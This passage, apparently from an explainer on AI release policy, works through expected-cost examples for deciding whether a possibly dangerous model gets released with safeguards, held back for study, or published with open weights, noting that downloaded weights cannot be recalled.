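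One option is to cap the total risk first. If a public body accepted a 1% chance of a disaster over the next 20 releases, each release could carry a risk of about 0.05%. If a dangerous model again has a 5% chance of leading to a disaster, the chance that a model is dangerous could be as high as 1% before the model needed safeguards, which corresponds to an L of 99. The cap still rests on a judgement, but people can discuss a 1% risk over 20 releases more easily than the price of an irreversible loss.

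Irreversibility can also be a reason to wait, but only if waiting brings useful evidence. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous and L is 1,000. Releasing it now without safeguards then has an expected cost of 20, measured in unnecessary sets of safeguards. A six-month delay costs 12. If a study during that time would certainly reveal any danger, waiting is better. If it would reveal only half of the dangerous cases, the remaining expected harm is 10, so waiting costs 22 in total and releasing the model now is better. In this example, adding safeguards now is better than either option, because it costs at most 1.

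Delay can also cause permanent losses, for example if patients die before a model helps find a treatment. But a developer that holds a model back can usually release it later. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June, although this would not undo an attack that had already happened. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the downloaded copies, so when it decides whether to publish, wrongly judging the model safe is much harder to correct than wrongly judging it dangerous.
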